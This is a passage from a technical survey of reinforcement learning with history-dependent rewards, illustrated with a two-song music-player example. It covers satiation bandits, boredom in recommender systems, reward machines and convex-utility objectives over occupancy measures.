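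Liu and colleagues bring the idea to the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns their payoffs as it goes. In the usual version the average payoffs never change. In their "rebounding" version, they fall and recover with the satiation level s described earlier, which follows

sₜ = c(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + noise,

where u is 1 after a play and 0 otherwise, c is the carry-over, and the reward is b − λsₜ.

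An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward finds the best schedule when the options are identical and there is no noise, but it can miss the best schedule when the options are unequal. For example, the song from the opening section pays 10, 8, 7 and 6.5 on four plays in a row, and a second song might pay 6.5 when fresh. Over four plays, the greedy agent plays the first song three times and then gets 6.5 from either song, for a total of 31.5. Playing the second song third and then returning to the first gives 10, 8, 6.5 and 8.5, for a total of 33, because it gives up 0.5 on the third play and gains 2 on the fourth.

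Such planning doesn't have to look far ahead. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, with five options and 30 steps, computing the best complete schedule took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of at most 15 steps took under two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

If the agent does not know how quickly satiation lowers each option's reward, it must estimate this. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, that plays each option many times in a row. The first reward gives the base value, and each later one shows how far satiation has lowered it. For the song that pays 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, the drops from the base value are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. Each drop after the first is half the previous one plus 2. This is a straight line whose slope is the carry-over c, so c is ½. Its intercept, 2, is c times λ, so λ is 4. When the rewards are noisy, the algorithm fits the line by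 least squares and then plans with its estimates.

Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret, the shortfall from the reward a planner with full knowledge would get. Liu and colleagues prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, and their simulations are consistent with this. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because they compare the algorithm with the best plan for the next few steps, starting from whatever satiation the algorithm has already caused. If it has worn out a listener's favourite song, the plan it is compared with also starts with that song worn out. The exploration phase causes a lot of satiation, since it takes up about 54 of 400 plays and repeats each of five songs for around eleven plays in a row, which few listeners would tolerate.

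### Counting from the last switch

*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) uses a whole number for each option instead of a continuous level. A positive number counts the steps since the agent stopped playing the option, and a negative number counts how many times in a row the agent has played it. The expected reward can be any function of this number with values between 0 and 1, provided that more plays in a row never raise it. This model can represent the two-song example once the payoffs are rescaled. It can also represent a song that is welcome after one particular interval but unwelcome after a shorter or longer one, which a steadily draining stock cannot.

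The count also loses information that the stock keeps. After one play of another song, the count is the same whether the listener had just heard A once or ten times in a row, but the stock still differs. Neither can be calculated from the other, and which is better depends on the preference.

With such general rewards, a greedy agent can do very badly. In one of Laforgue and colleagues' examples, the first option gives a reward of 1 when fresh and a small ε when repeated, while the second always gives 0. A greedy agent never picks the second option, because ε is more than 0. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.01, it collects a total reward of about 2, while an agent that alternates collects 50. Greed works for the two songs only because the other song, when fresh, always gives more reward than a repeat.

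An experiment with five options shows a less obvious failure. The first option pays 0.95, but only after exactly three steps without it. The second pays 0.96 after nine or more steps without it, and the others pay 0.15 at any time. At the ninth step, both of the first two options are ready, and the greedy rule takes the second because it pays more. The wait for the first option then exceeds three steps, so its payoff drops to zero and the greedy agent never plays it again. From then on the agent averages 0.24 per step, whereas playing the first option after every three of the 0.15 options would average 0.35.

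Finding the best schedule for these problems is NP-hard even for an agent that knows every payoff, so making a reward Markov does not make it easy to maximise. Laforgue and colleagues prove that, with K options, repeating a suitable block of d plays falls short of the best schedule by at most (K + 2)/d per play. For five songs and a block of 50 plays, that is 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their learning algorithm searches for a good block. When it estimates payoffs, it ignores the first play of each option within a block, because that payoff still depends on the block before. Its regret over T plays grows at about T^(3/4). Finding the best block is also NP-hard, so in practice they use an approximate search.

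### Evidence from films and advertisements

The results so far rest on assumed forms of satiation. *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, 2018) tested one against data. The state is the list of the last w recommendations. Each option has a recency score, which adds 1 if the option was recommended one step ago, ½ if two steps ago, ⅓ if three, and so on. The expected reward is a polynomial in that score. With w = 1, the score s is 1 for a repeat and 0 otherwise, and the rewards in the two-song example are 10 − 5s for A and 8 − 4s for B.

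They fitted the model to MovieLens-100k, a public set of film ratings. They sorted each user's ratings by time and averaged the ratings of each genre at each level of recency. Average ratings for comedy, action and thrillers fell as people rated more films of the same genre, while ratings for drama rose at first and then fell. A straight line explained none of the variation in the drama averages, but a quadratic explained 77% of it. A fifth-degree polynomial explained 81% to 91% of the variation, depending on the genre.

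Boredom would produce this pattern, but the data cannot establish the cause. As Warlop and colleagues note, the timestamps show when people submitted a rating, which may be long after they watched the film. Someone who rates thrillers in one sitting, starting with their favourites, would produce the same decline without being bored by any of them.

Warlop and colleagues then built a simulated user partly from these fits, with ten genres and a memory of five choices. Their algorithm, LinUCRL, estimates the polynomial for each genre, uses optimistic estimates for what it has tried least, and plans for the long run. After 2,000 steps it averaged a rating of 3.54, close to the best possible 3.555. An algorithm that estimated the same polynomials but always took the best immediate reward averaged 3.43. A greedy agent that already knew the polynomials scored 3.536, so most of that gap came from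 learning them, and planning mattered far less for this simulated user.

Planning mattered more with advertisements. The advertising company Criteo had shown the same people two versions of a display, A and B, in varying proportions, and logged 350 million records over 15 days. Warlop and colleagues estimated the click rate of each version after every possible sequence of the last ten displays, 1,024 in all, and used the estimates as a simulator. This is how much each strategy improved on always showing A over 2,000 steps:

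| Strategy | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Always show B | 46.0% |
| LinUCRL, learning as it goes | 66.7% |
| Greedy, knowing the click rates | 61.3% |
| Best long-run policy, knowing the click rates | 95.2% |

LinUCRL beat the well-informed greedy agent even though its polynomial did not match the simulator. These results come from a simulator, not a live test. People who saw A ten times in a row may have differed from people who saw a mixture, so some of the apparent effect of history may be a difference between users.

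### How fast the state grows

Each choice the agent remembers multiplies the number of states by the number of options. With ten genres and a memory of five choices, there are 100,000 possible histories. With 149 items instead of ten genres, there are more than 73 billion. Zvi and Kaminka (2026) raise this objection against Warlop and colleagues in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* and conclude that planning over such histories becomes impractical.

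Warlop and colleagues partly solve this problem with LinUCRL, which uses the structure of the reward to reduce the data it needs. It estimates only six coefficients per genre, so it can learn about a history without visiting it, and its regret bound does not grow with the number of states. In the film simulation, a standard algorithm that treated each history separately made no progress, because 2,000 steps are too few to see most histories even once. But LinUCRL still has to go through every history to plan, so its computation grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

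Zvi and Kaminka do without planning in their work on ElliQ, a commercial companion robot that suggests activities to older people, one after another, until the user declines. They assume that each user has a threshold for each activity. In the simplest case, the threshold is the number of sessions that must pass before the user will consider the activity again, after which the user accepts with a fixed probability. The algorithm narrows down the threshold with a kind of binary search and then estimates the probability. It stores a counter and a few running statistics for each activity, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of activities.

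In simulations with 117 user profiles and 42 activities, users accepted 4.58 suggestions per session once the algorithm had learned the spacing thresholds, compared with 2.49 under Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that did not use the thresholds. But the simulated users followed the threshold rule, and Zvi and Kaminka drew most of the thresholds at random. The gain shows that the algorithm can find thresholds where they exist. Learning them also took 562 sessions on average, about nine months at two sessions a day.

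They also report a trial with 34 real users, in which a bandit worked within the company's limits on repetition. Acceptance rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's existing rules. The same limits seem to have applied to those rules, so the trial is better evidence about learning preferences than about boredom.

### Knowing what to record

A designer who augments the state has to decide what to add, and a poor choice can hide the effect of history on reward. If Warlop and colleagues had modelled ratings as a linear function of recency, they would have concluded that recent viewing made no difference to ratings of drama. These models also track each option separately, so they miss interactions between options. Liu and colleagues give the example of a diner who is tired of one pizzeria and therefore avoids another, and they leave such interactions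 to future work.

Even if the right quantity is known, the agent may not be able to observe it. A music player can log its own choices, but the log won't include a song that the listener heard on the radio and is now tired of. In Liu and colleagues' model, random disturbances change the satiation level between plays, and the agent learns the level only by playing the option again. The problem is then partially observable, so the agent has to act on an estimate of the state.

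One reply is to learn the summary of the history instead of specifying it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) starts from scores for whole trajectories and drops the usual assumption that a human evaluator judges each step independently. A recurrent neural network, whose memory carries over from step to step, learns to divide each score among the steps. In experiments, this memory recovered the hidden information that the reward depended on, and agents trained with it performed as well as agents given the true hidden state.

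With this approach, the designer doesn't have to name the relevant facts, but the scored trajectories still have to contain evidence of them. If no trajectory repeats a song, no network can learn from the data that listeners tire of repetition. The agent also needs the network's memory as an input, for the same reason that the music player needs to know the last song.

### Whether the hypothesis still says anything

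If a designer may add anything to the state, they may add the whole history. Every preference that meets the first four axioms then has a Markov reward, but a critic can fairly complain that the hypothesis holds only because the difficulty has moved from the reward to the state. Such a state would also be of little use, because the agent would never be in the same state twice. It could learn from experience only by guessing which histories are alike, which is the original problem.

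The complaint has more force against the bare claim that some reward always exists than against the theorem. The first four axioms exclude some goals whatever the state contains, such as goals with constraints on expected totals. The fifth axiom tests the particular state chosen, and the two-song preference fails it without a record of the last song and passes with one. The assumption that a short record is enough can also turn out to be false. If the last song is enough, a listener wants the same things next after an evening of A, B, A as after an evening of B, B, A.

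A designer can therefore check a proposed state by looking for two histories that it records identically but that leave people with different preferences. If any such pair exists, the state is too small. The theorem does not show which fact is missing.

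## Reward machines: giving the reward a finite memory

A designer can write down which histories should earn a reward, instead of choosing facts to add to the state, and have a program compute what the agent must keep track of. This still enlarges the state, but it also provides a description of how the reward works that learning algorithms can use.

### From temporal logic to machines

A non-Markovian reward decision process is a Markov environment whose reward depends on history. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) attached the rewards in such a process to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their algorithm converts the process into an equivalent Markov decision process. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains that a temporal formula picks out a set of finite sequences of states, whereas an ordinary logical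 formula picks out a set of states.

*Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) uses four operators that refer to the past: "previously", "once", "always in the past" and "since". The rewards for the two songs can be written with "previously" alone. "A now, and not A previously" earns 10, "A now, and A previously" earns 5, and two similar formulas give the rewards of 8 and 4 for B. Because "previously" is false by definition at the first step, the first play of the evening counts as fresh without a separate rule.

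The 1997 method makes the reward Markov by adding true-or-false variables to the state, here "A previously" and "B previously", with a rule for updating each one. "A previously" is true at the next step exactly when A is playing now. These variables can be a wasteful way to store history. If a song becomes fresh only after five steps without it, the method needs five variables, which have 32 combinations, whereas a count of the steps since the song's last play needs only six values. The 1996 method finds the smallest enlarged problem but has to list every state, which the 1997 method avoids. With the 1997 method, the planner can also ignore a variable wherever it makes no difference to the best policy. For example, if bad weather makes every delivery too risky, how long ago a customer placed an order no longer matters.

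Formulas can also describe the future. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* compares the two styles using examples. Giving children dessert because they have been good all day fits a formula about the past, and promising them a film if they tidy their room fits one about the future. Satiation fits a formula about the past, since the value of a song depends on what has already played.

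### What a reward machine consists of

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use an automaton instead of formulas, an idea they first proposed in 2018 and developed in a journal article in 2022. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as inputs arrive. A reward machine has four parts:

- **Machine states.** A finite set U contains a starting state u₀. There may also be terminal states, which end the task.
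- **Events.** A set P contains named events that the agent can detect, such as "song A plays".
- **Transitions.** A function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state, where u is the current one and σ is the set of events that have just happened.
- **Rewards.** A function δᵣ(u) gives each machine state its own Markov reward, r(s, a, s′).

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that happened in a step. In a *simple* reward machine, the reward is just a number that depends on the machine state and the events.

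The two songs need a simple machine with three states:

| Machine state | If A plays | If B plays |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reward 10, go to After A | Reward 8, go to After B |
| After A | Reward 5, stay | Reward 8, go to After B |
| After B | Reward 10, go to After A | Reward 4, stay |

The plays A, A, B, A earn 10, 5, 8 and 10. Two states would not be enough, because each row has a different pair of rewards.

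An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that machines with more states can express any reward that depends on history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition.

### Several levels of satiation

Suppose each good has three levels of satiation, 0, 1 and 2. Consuming the good raises its level by one, up to 2, and each step without it lowers the level by one, down to 0. For a single song, the machine has three states, which might give rewards of 10, 7 and 5.

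With several goods, the machine has to record a level for each. Suppose a diner can eat any combination of dishes at each meal. The diner can then reach every combination of levels by eating all the dishes until they are at the top level, then stopping each one early enough for it to fall to the intended level. Each combination also needs its own machine state, because any two combinations differ in the level of at least one dish, and a meal of that dish alone would earn a different reward in each. With n levels for each of m goods, the machine therefore needs nᵐ states. Three levels and ten dishes require 59,049 states, and five levels and twenty dishes require about 95 trillion.

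The music player needs fewer states because it plays only one song at a time. With three levels for each of two songs, only six of the nine combinations can occur.

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) run several machines in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards. A designer could then write a three-state machine for each dish, or 30 states for ten dishes. The agent still faces 59,049 combinations, but it receives each one as a list of ten satiation levels, and a neural network may generalise from one list to another. This only works when the dishes satiate independently. If eating soup makes stew less appealing, one machine has to cover both.

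### Combining the machine with the environment

At each step, the two parts work together as follows:

1. The environment is in state s and the machine is in state u. The agent chooses an action a on the basis of both.
2. The environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on u.
3. The labelling function lists the events in that step.
4. The machine issues the reward and moves to its next state, u′.
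5. The agent chooses its next action on the basis of s′ and u′.

The pairs (s, u) are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is p(s′ | s, a) if the machine's rules lead from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. Every policy has the same expected return in this combined problem as in the original one, so any algorithm that finds optimal policies for Markov problems also finds them here. In the two-song example, the environment has one state and the machine has three, which gives three pairs.

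The agent has to see u as well as s, as with any record added to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* gives the example of a robot that should make coffee on request. If the robot keeps no record of requests, it may learn to make coffee all the time or never.

### Reusing each experience

Ordinary learning on the pairs wastes experience. An agent that plays A after B learns that A pays 10 in that situation, but learns nothing about playing A after A. The machine's rules already contain the answer. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore replay each step once for every machine state, including those that the machine was not in. They call the extra data counterfactual experience. For each machine state ū, the algorithm looks up the reward r̄ and the next machine state ū′, and moves its estimate of the return, q(s, ū, a), towards

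r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. One play of A yields three lessons: it pays 10 from Start, 5 from After A and 10 from After B. One play of each song covers all six entries in the table. The estimates still need repeated updates, but Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a tabular version converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

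Reusing experience across machine states is safe only if the environment behaves the same way in every state. This assumption fails if listeners switch the player off when they are bored. The counterfactual rewards are also accurate only if the machine is. If a designer has guessed how much a listener dislikes repetition, counterfactual experience applies that guess to more training data without testing it.

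One of their experiments resembles the two-song problem. A simulated running robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between points A and B and had 1,000 steps to complete as many as possible. With counterfactual experience, it completed nine laps on average by the end of training. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each move between machine states, completed about six. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot, whereas the agent trained with counterfactual experience learned to slow down before turning. A standard algorithm that was given the machine state but did not reuse experience performed no better than random even after 30 million steps.

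Counterfactual experience was much less reliable when the robot earned its reward only at the end of a chain of five points. Replaying a step for other machine states rarely produced a reward in that task, and the hierarchical method did best. One remedy for such sparse rewards is to reward partial progress. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a quantitative temporal logic to build monitors that give a steady stream of graded rewards instead of all-or-nothing ones.

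Replay also takes more computation, because the tabular version makes one update per machine state. For the diner with ten dishes, that would be 59,049 updates per meal.

### Learning with guarantees

QR-Max, an algorithm from Trapasso and colleagues, learns the environment's dynamics once and reuses them in every state of the reward machine. It treats the result of an action in a given environment state as known once the agent has tried the action there often enough. Until then, it assumes the action leads to the highest possible return, which encourages the agent to try it. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all but a polynomial number of the agent's steps are near-optimal.

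The bound for QR-Max shows why it needs fewer observations. Suppose there are 225 positions, four actions and ten machine states, and each estimate takes 100 observations. An algorithm that treats each pair of position and machine state separately needs 225 × 10 × 4 × 100 = 900,000 observations. QR-Max needs 225 × 4 × 100 = 90,000 for the environment. If the machine is deterministic, QR-Max needs only one more observation for each pair of position and machine state, which adds 2,250. The agent does not have to know the machine's rules in advance, but it must see the machine's current state. The second term still grows with the number of machine states, so adding satiation levels still requires more observations, though far fewer than with the first algorithm.

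Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies goals over endless sequences, such as repeating a task periodically. The method again combines the environment with an automaton. Shao argues that earlier provably optimal algorithms are impractical because they need too much data and their key settings are hard to choose. Shao develops a provably optimal algorithm that needs fewer samples.

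### Machines that nobody writes by hand

An agent can also infer a reward machine from the rewards it receives, but noise in those rewards makes this difficult. In the main example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent collects equipment, finds gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices vary. An ordinary reward machine assigns an exact number to each transition, so either no machine fits the agent's records or the one that does is huge because it encodes every price fluctuation as a separate rule.

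A stochastic reward machine assigns a probability distribution to each transition instead. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and uses it to learn a policy. If a reward differs from its expected value by more than a known bound on the noise, the guess is wrong. The agent then adjusts the expected values or, if that is not enough, uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that fits. In two case studies, this worked better than methods that ignore the noise or average it out.

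The method assumes that noise does not hide real differences. Suppose a listener rates fresh plays anywhere from 0 to 10 and repeats between 4 and 5. The bound on the noise must then be wide enough to cover both ranges, so the algorithm may treat fresh plays and repeats as the same event with the same reward and miss the listener's boredom.

This approach still needs a labelling function. The earlier *Neural Reward Machines* trained a network to recognise events when the automaton was known. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the network and the automaton together. The network assigns each observation probabilities over a set of symbols, and learned tables turn these into probabilities over machine states and rewards. The network and tables are trained jointly to predict the agent's rewards.

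The experiments tested the model on navigation tasks where the agent had to visit some items, sometimes in a fixed order, and sometimes avoid others. The model generally outperformed agents with recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with items to avoid, where mistakes brought immediate penalties. Allowing 30 machine states instead of five made little difference. But the model was given the correct number of symbols, which a designer would not usually know for a new task.

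*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description in ordinary language. A language model names the events and writes the machine, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, acts as the labelling function. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to an expert-written one, and in the other six it was malformed. The policy-learning experiments used the expert-written machines, so they test how well the system reads images rather than the whole process.

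On a task that required visiting three coloured triangles in a repeating loop, the agent completed as many cycles as one with perfect labels. The best method without a machine completed about a third as many. On a task that required picking up a ball, then a box, then another ball, the agent succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 44% for the best method without a machine.

Misread images can put the machine in the wrong state, so the system keeps a probability for each machine state. This helped in a robotics domain with unreliable labels, but success on one task that involved closing and locking a drawer and a window was still only 53%, compared with 97% with perfect labels. How long the machine stays in the wrong state depends on its design. In the two-song machine, the next correctly read play corrects the error, because that play alone determines the new state. With several satiation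 levels, an error can last until the level reaches the top or bottom of its range. In a fixed sequence such as ball, box, ball, the error may never go away.

### What a finite memory can count

Reward machines are well suited to the rule "not the same song twice in a row". With N songs, the machine needs N + 1 states, one for the start and one for each song that could have come last. The rule "no song twice in one evening" is much harder to represent, because the machine must record the set of songs already played, and with twenty songs there are more than a million possible sets.

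A finite machine cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting visits to a state. Suppose the first play of a song is worth 10, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on. Every count has a different reward, so an exact machine would need infinitely many states, but an approximate one may be good enough. If the machine stops counting at 20, it gives a reward of 0.5 for each later play, which is never more than 0.5 too high.

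Satiation that recovers is even easier to approximate, because the effect of each play fades over time. In the model from Liu and colleagues, the song whose rewards were 10, 8, 7 and 6.5 had a carry-over of one half, so plays more than five steps ago can change its reward by at most 0.125 in total. A machine with 32 states, one for each pattern of plays and rests over the last five steps, is therefore accurate to within 0.125.

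The limit matters more for balance over a long period. Suppose a listener always wants whichever of two songs, A and B, has had fewer plays. The reward then depends on the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. A pushdown machine can track this difference because it has a stack, an unbounded memory that gives access only to its top item. While A leads, the machine adds a marker to the stack when A plays and removes one when B plays. But a single stack cannot keep separate unlimited counts for several songs. The machine also has infinitely many possible configurations, so an algorithm cannot replay each experience for all of them.

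Numeric extensions let a reward machine respond to quantities as well as to true-or-false events. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) proposes one such extension. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define events with formulas about real-valued signals, including their recent behavior. A designer could keep the machine small by using an event such as "satiation is above 0.8", but something outside the machine would have to calculate the satiation level, which amounts to adding it to the state.

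### Events that nobody named

A reward machine can respond only to events that its labelling function recognises. If a music library adds song C, the two-song machine has no event for it and no state to track it. The learned machines above reduce the work of defining events but do not remove this restriction. If repeating C has never changed an agent's reward, the agent's experience contains no evidence that repeating it matters.

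More general events can help. The labelling function that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use can look at the whole sequence so far, instead of a single step. A designer could define the event "this song was also the last one", which would apply even to songs made after the designer wrote the machine. "New to this agent" would be more general still. But the labelling function would then need a growing record of everything the agent has met and a rule for deciding whether two things are the same, which would leave little for the machine itself to do.

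Exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for observations unfamiliar to the agent, do something similar without a list of events. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen tested two such bonuses on five neural networks with memory and one without in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). One bonus, E3B, depends on how much an observation differs from earlier ones in the same episode. The table gives success rates for three of the networks, first without E3B and then with it. GRU is a standard recurrent network, and GatedDeltaNet is a newer design.

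| Task | GRU | GatedDeltaNet | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an invisible path by trial and error | 14% → 18% | 17% → 63% | 6% → 0% |
| Find a cue and use it later to choose a turning | 50% → 92% | 76% → 97% | 35% → 50% |
| Repeat ten symbols in reverse order | 90% → 90% | 33% → 31% | 0% → 0% |

On the path task, a wrong step sent the agent back to the start, so exploration helped only if the agent could remember what it had found. On the cue task, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the bonus led the agent to look for the cue, and most of the networks with memory could remember that one fact. The symbols appeared on a fixed schedule, so there was nothing to explore.

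Malegaonkar and colleagues also worked out reward machines for these tasks. The path task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a visible goal, so a machine with a single state reproduces its reward and records nothing about the path. A reward machine tracks what the reward depends on, which may be much less than the agent needs to remember to earn it. In the two-song example, the reward happens to depend on the same thing the agent needs to remember, which is the last song played.

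In another version of the path task, each step off the path carried a small penalty. This did not change the best policy, but without a bonus every network's success rate fell to 0% as the agents settled on squares they had learned were safe. Either bonus brought GatedDeltaNet back to nearly 60%, though one was only 0.3 times the penalty per step. The network without memory stayed at 1% or below.

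## Variety as a property of the whole pattern of behaviour

A reward machine still gives the agent reward one step at a time. That suits a listener who enjoys a song less just after hearing it, but not one who wants about a third of the evening to be jazz. To represent the second preference, some researchers score the occupancy measure, the share of time an agent spends in each state, instead of adding up rewards. If j is the share of time spent on jazz, the score could be −(j − ⅓)², which is highest when j is one third and falls as j moves away from it.

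The approach is called convex reinforcement learning when it minimises a convex function of occupancy, concave-utility reinforcement learning when it maximises a concave one (which is equivalent), and general-utility reinforcement learning when the function can have any shape. Besides variety, such functions can express imitation, where the agent tries to match an expert's occupancy, and limits on the time it spends in dangerous states.

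### Why a linear score never requires a mixture

Let p be the share of plays that go to song A, and suppose for now that repetition does not change what a song is worth. An ordinary reward of 10 for A and 8 for B gives an average of

10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p,

which is highest at p = 1, where the player plays only A and scores 10. If both songs were worth 10, every value of p would score 10. A mixture would then be as good as playing only A, but no better.

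The same holds in larger environments. The occupancies that an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. For the two songs, the polytope is the line from p = 0 to p = 1. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie, so for any Markov reward some deterministic policy is optimal. A deterministic policy can still produce variety if, for example, the player's state records the last song and the player alternates. But in that case the variety comes from a drop in payoff after a repeat, and here the payoff does not drop.

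Now let the score be concave:

U(p) = 10√p + 8√(1 − p).

Because of the square roots, extra time on a song adds less to the score the larger that song's share already is. The slope of the score is 5/√p − 4/√(1 − p), which is zero at p = 25/41, or about 0.61. The best policy therefore mixes the two songs and scores about 12.8, compared with 10 for playing only A.

This is a preference for variety, not a case of satiation, because the order of the songs doesn't affect the score. Playing all the As and then all the Bs scores the same as interleaving them.

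### Paying less for whatever is already common

The best-known objective of this kind is entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent could usefully learn to do before it has any task. Their main answer is to maximise

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s),

where d(s) is the share of time in state s. The entropy is zero if the agent stays in one state, and it is highest if the agent divides its time equally among all of them.

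Entropy alone is a poor model of taste. If a listener likes ten songs in a library and dislikes the other ninety, the policy with the highest entropy plays disliked songs 90% of the time. A designer would have to combine entropy with enjoyment, or weight the songs as the square-root score does.

Entropy is concave in the occupancy but not in the policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average the time they spend in each state. A direct search over policies can therefore get stuck. Hazan and colleagues avoid this by building up a mixture of policies:

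1. Estimate how much time the current mixture spends in each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to the slope of the entropy there, −log d(s) − 1. A state that takes up 1% of the time pays about 3.6, and one that takes up half of it pays about −0.3.
3. Use a standard method to find a policy that is best for this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat.

For a smooth objective, the number of rounds they need does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, because its slope becomes infinite as d(s) approaches zero, so they optimise a smoothed version. The bound on the number of rounds for this version grows with the number of states.

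Zahavy and colleagues describe this procedure as a game that works for any convex objective. A concave curve lies below all its tangents, so its height at any point is the lowest value that any tangent takes there. Each tangent is a straight line, so it corresponds to an ordinary Markov reward plus a constant. One player chooses a policy to raise the score, and the other chooses a tangent, and therefore a reward, to lower it. The second player can simply use the tangent at the average occupancy so far. If the first player always responds with the best policy for that reward, the game becomes Hazan and colleagues' algorithm.

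With the square-root score, the tangent pays 5/√p for A and 4/√(1 − p) for B, where p is now A's average share so far. Suppose that the first policy plays only A, the second plays only B, and all policies have equal weight:

| Policies so far | Average share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.07 | 5.66 | Only A |
| 3 | 0.67 | 6.12 | 6.93 | Only B |
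| 4 | 0.50 | 7.07 | 5.66 | Only A |
| 5 | 0.60 | 6.45 | 6.32 | Only A |
| 6 | 0.67 | 6.12 | 6.93 | Only B |
| 7 | 0.57 | 6.61 | 6.11 | Only A |

A yields more reward than B when A's share is below 0.61 and less when it is above, so the average approaches 0.61. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with suitable algorithms for the two players, the shortfall after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. The agent can make a single learning update in each round and move on to the next reward without solving the round completely.

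### How far this rescues Markov reward

Reward is "enough" in the sense that the agent faces an ordinary Markov reward in every round of the game, so a designer can reuse existing learning algorithms.

No single reward from the sequence is enough to make the agent choose the right mixture, though. At p = 0.61, both songs give a reward of about 6.40. If those rewards were fixed permanently, the agent would have no reason to prefer the right mixture to playing only A. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that, for some environments and convex objectives, no fixed Markov reward has the same set of optimal occupancies as the objective. They use entropy as an example because maximising it can require a random policy, while every fixed reward has a deterministic optimum.

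The reward in the table falls because it depends on a record of past behaviour. In earlier proposals, that record was in the state or in a reward machine. Here the training procedure keeps it, and the trained agent may have no access to it.

The latest policy does not converge to the right behaviour either. Every policy in the table plays only one song, and only their average approaches the optimum. A designer can turn the average into behaviour in two ways. Hazan and colleagues draw one policy at random at the start of a run and follow it to the end. The alternative is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy, which picks action a in state s with probability d(s,a)/d(s). For the two songs, that policy chooses A with probability 61% at every play. Both methods produce the same expected occupancy and therefore the same score of 12.8.

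### One evening or many

A listener would immediately notice the difference between them. If the player draws one policy per evening, it plays only A on 61% of evenings and only B on the rest. No evening has any variety, but the score is still at its maximum because it depends on the occupancy averaged over all evenings.

Applying the same function to each evening separately gives a different result. An evening of A scores 10 and an evening of B scores 8, so the average is about 9.2, which is worse than playing A every night.

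The two calculations are U(E[d]), the score of the average occupancy, and E[U(d)], the average score of the occupancies in individual runs. They are equal when U is linear, as it is with ordinary rewards. When U is concave, the first is at least as large as the second, and the gap can be wide. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most work in the field optimises the first quantity, although anyone who runs the agent a few times experiences something closer to the second. They show that if a designer optimises for infinitely many runs but judges the agent on the pooled occupancy of n runs, the loss is at most a constant times 1/√n. This loss may be negligible for a chain of a thousand shops that cares only about what its players do in total, but the bound guarantees little for one listener on one evening.

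The weighted coin does much better than the random draw of a policy. Over an evening of two plays, the coin averages about 11.0, while a player that always plays one of each scores 12.7. Over twenty plays, the coin's results even out and it averages about 12.7, against 12.8 for exactly twelve As and eight Bs. In this environment, randomising at every step is nearly as good as keeping count when the evening is long.

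The gap between the two scores can remain even when runs are infinitely long. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show this in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, with a counterexample to a suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the gap fades. An agent makes one choice at the start and then stays in one of two states forever. The objective is to minimise the sum of squared occupancies, which favours an even spread. With γ = 0.9 and the first choice made by a fair coin flip, the expected occupancy is 0.1 for the starting state and 0.45 for each of the others, which scores 0.415. But every run spends 0.9 of its discounted time in a single state and scores 0.82. Santos and colleagues also prove that, for objectives with enough curvature, the gap is at least proportional to how much the occupancies vary from run to run.

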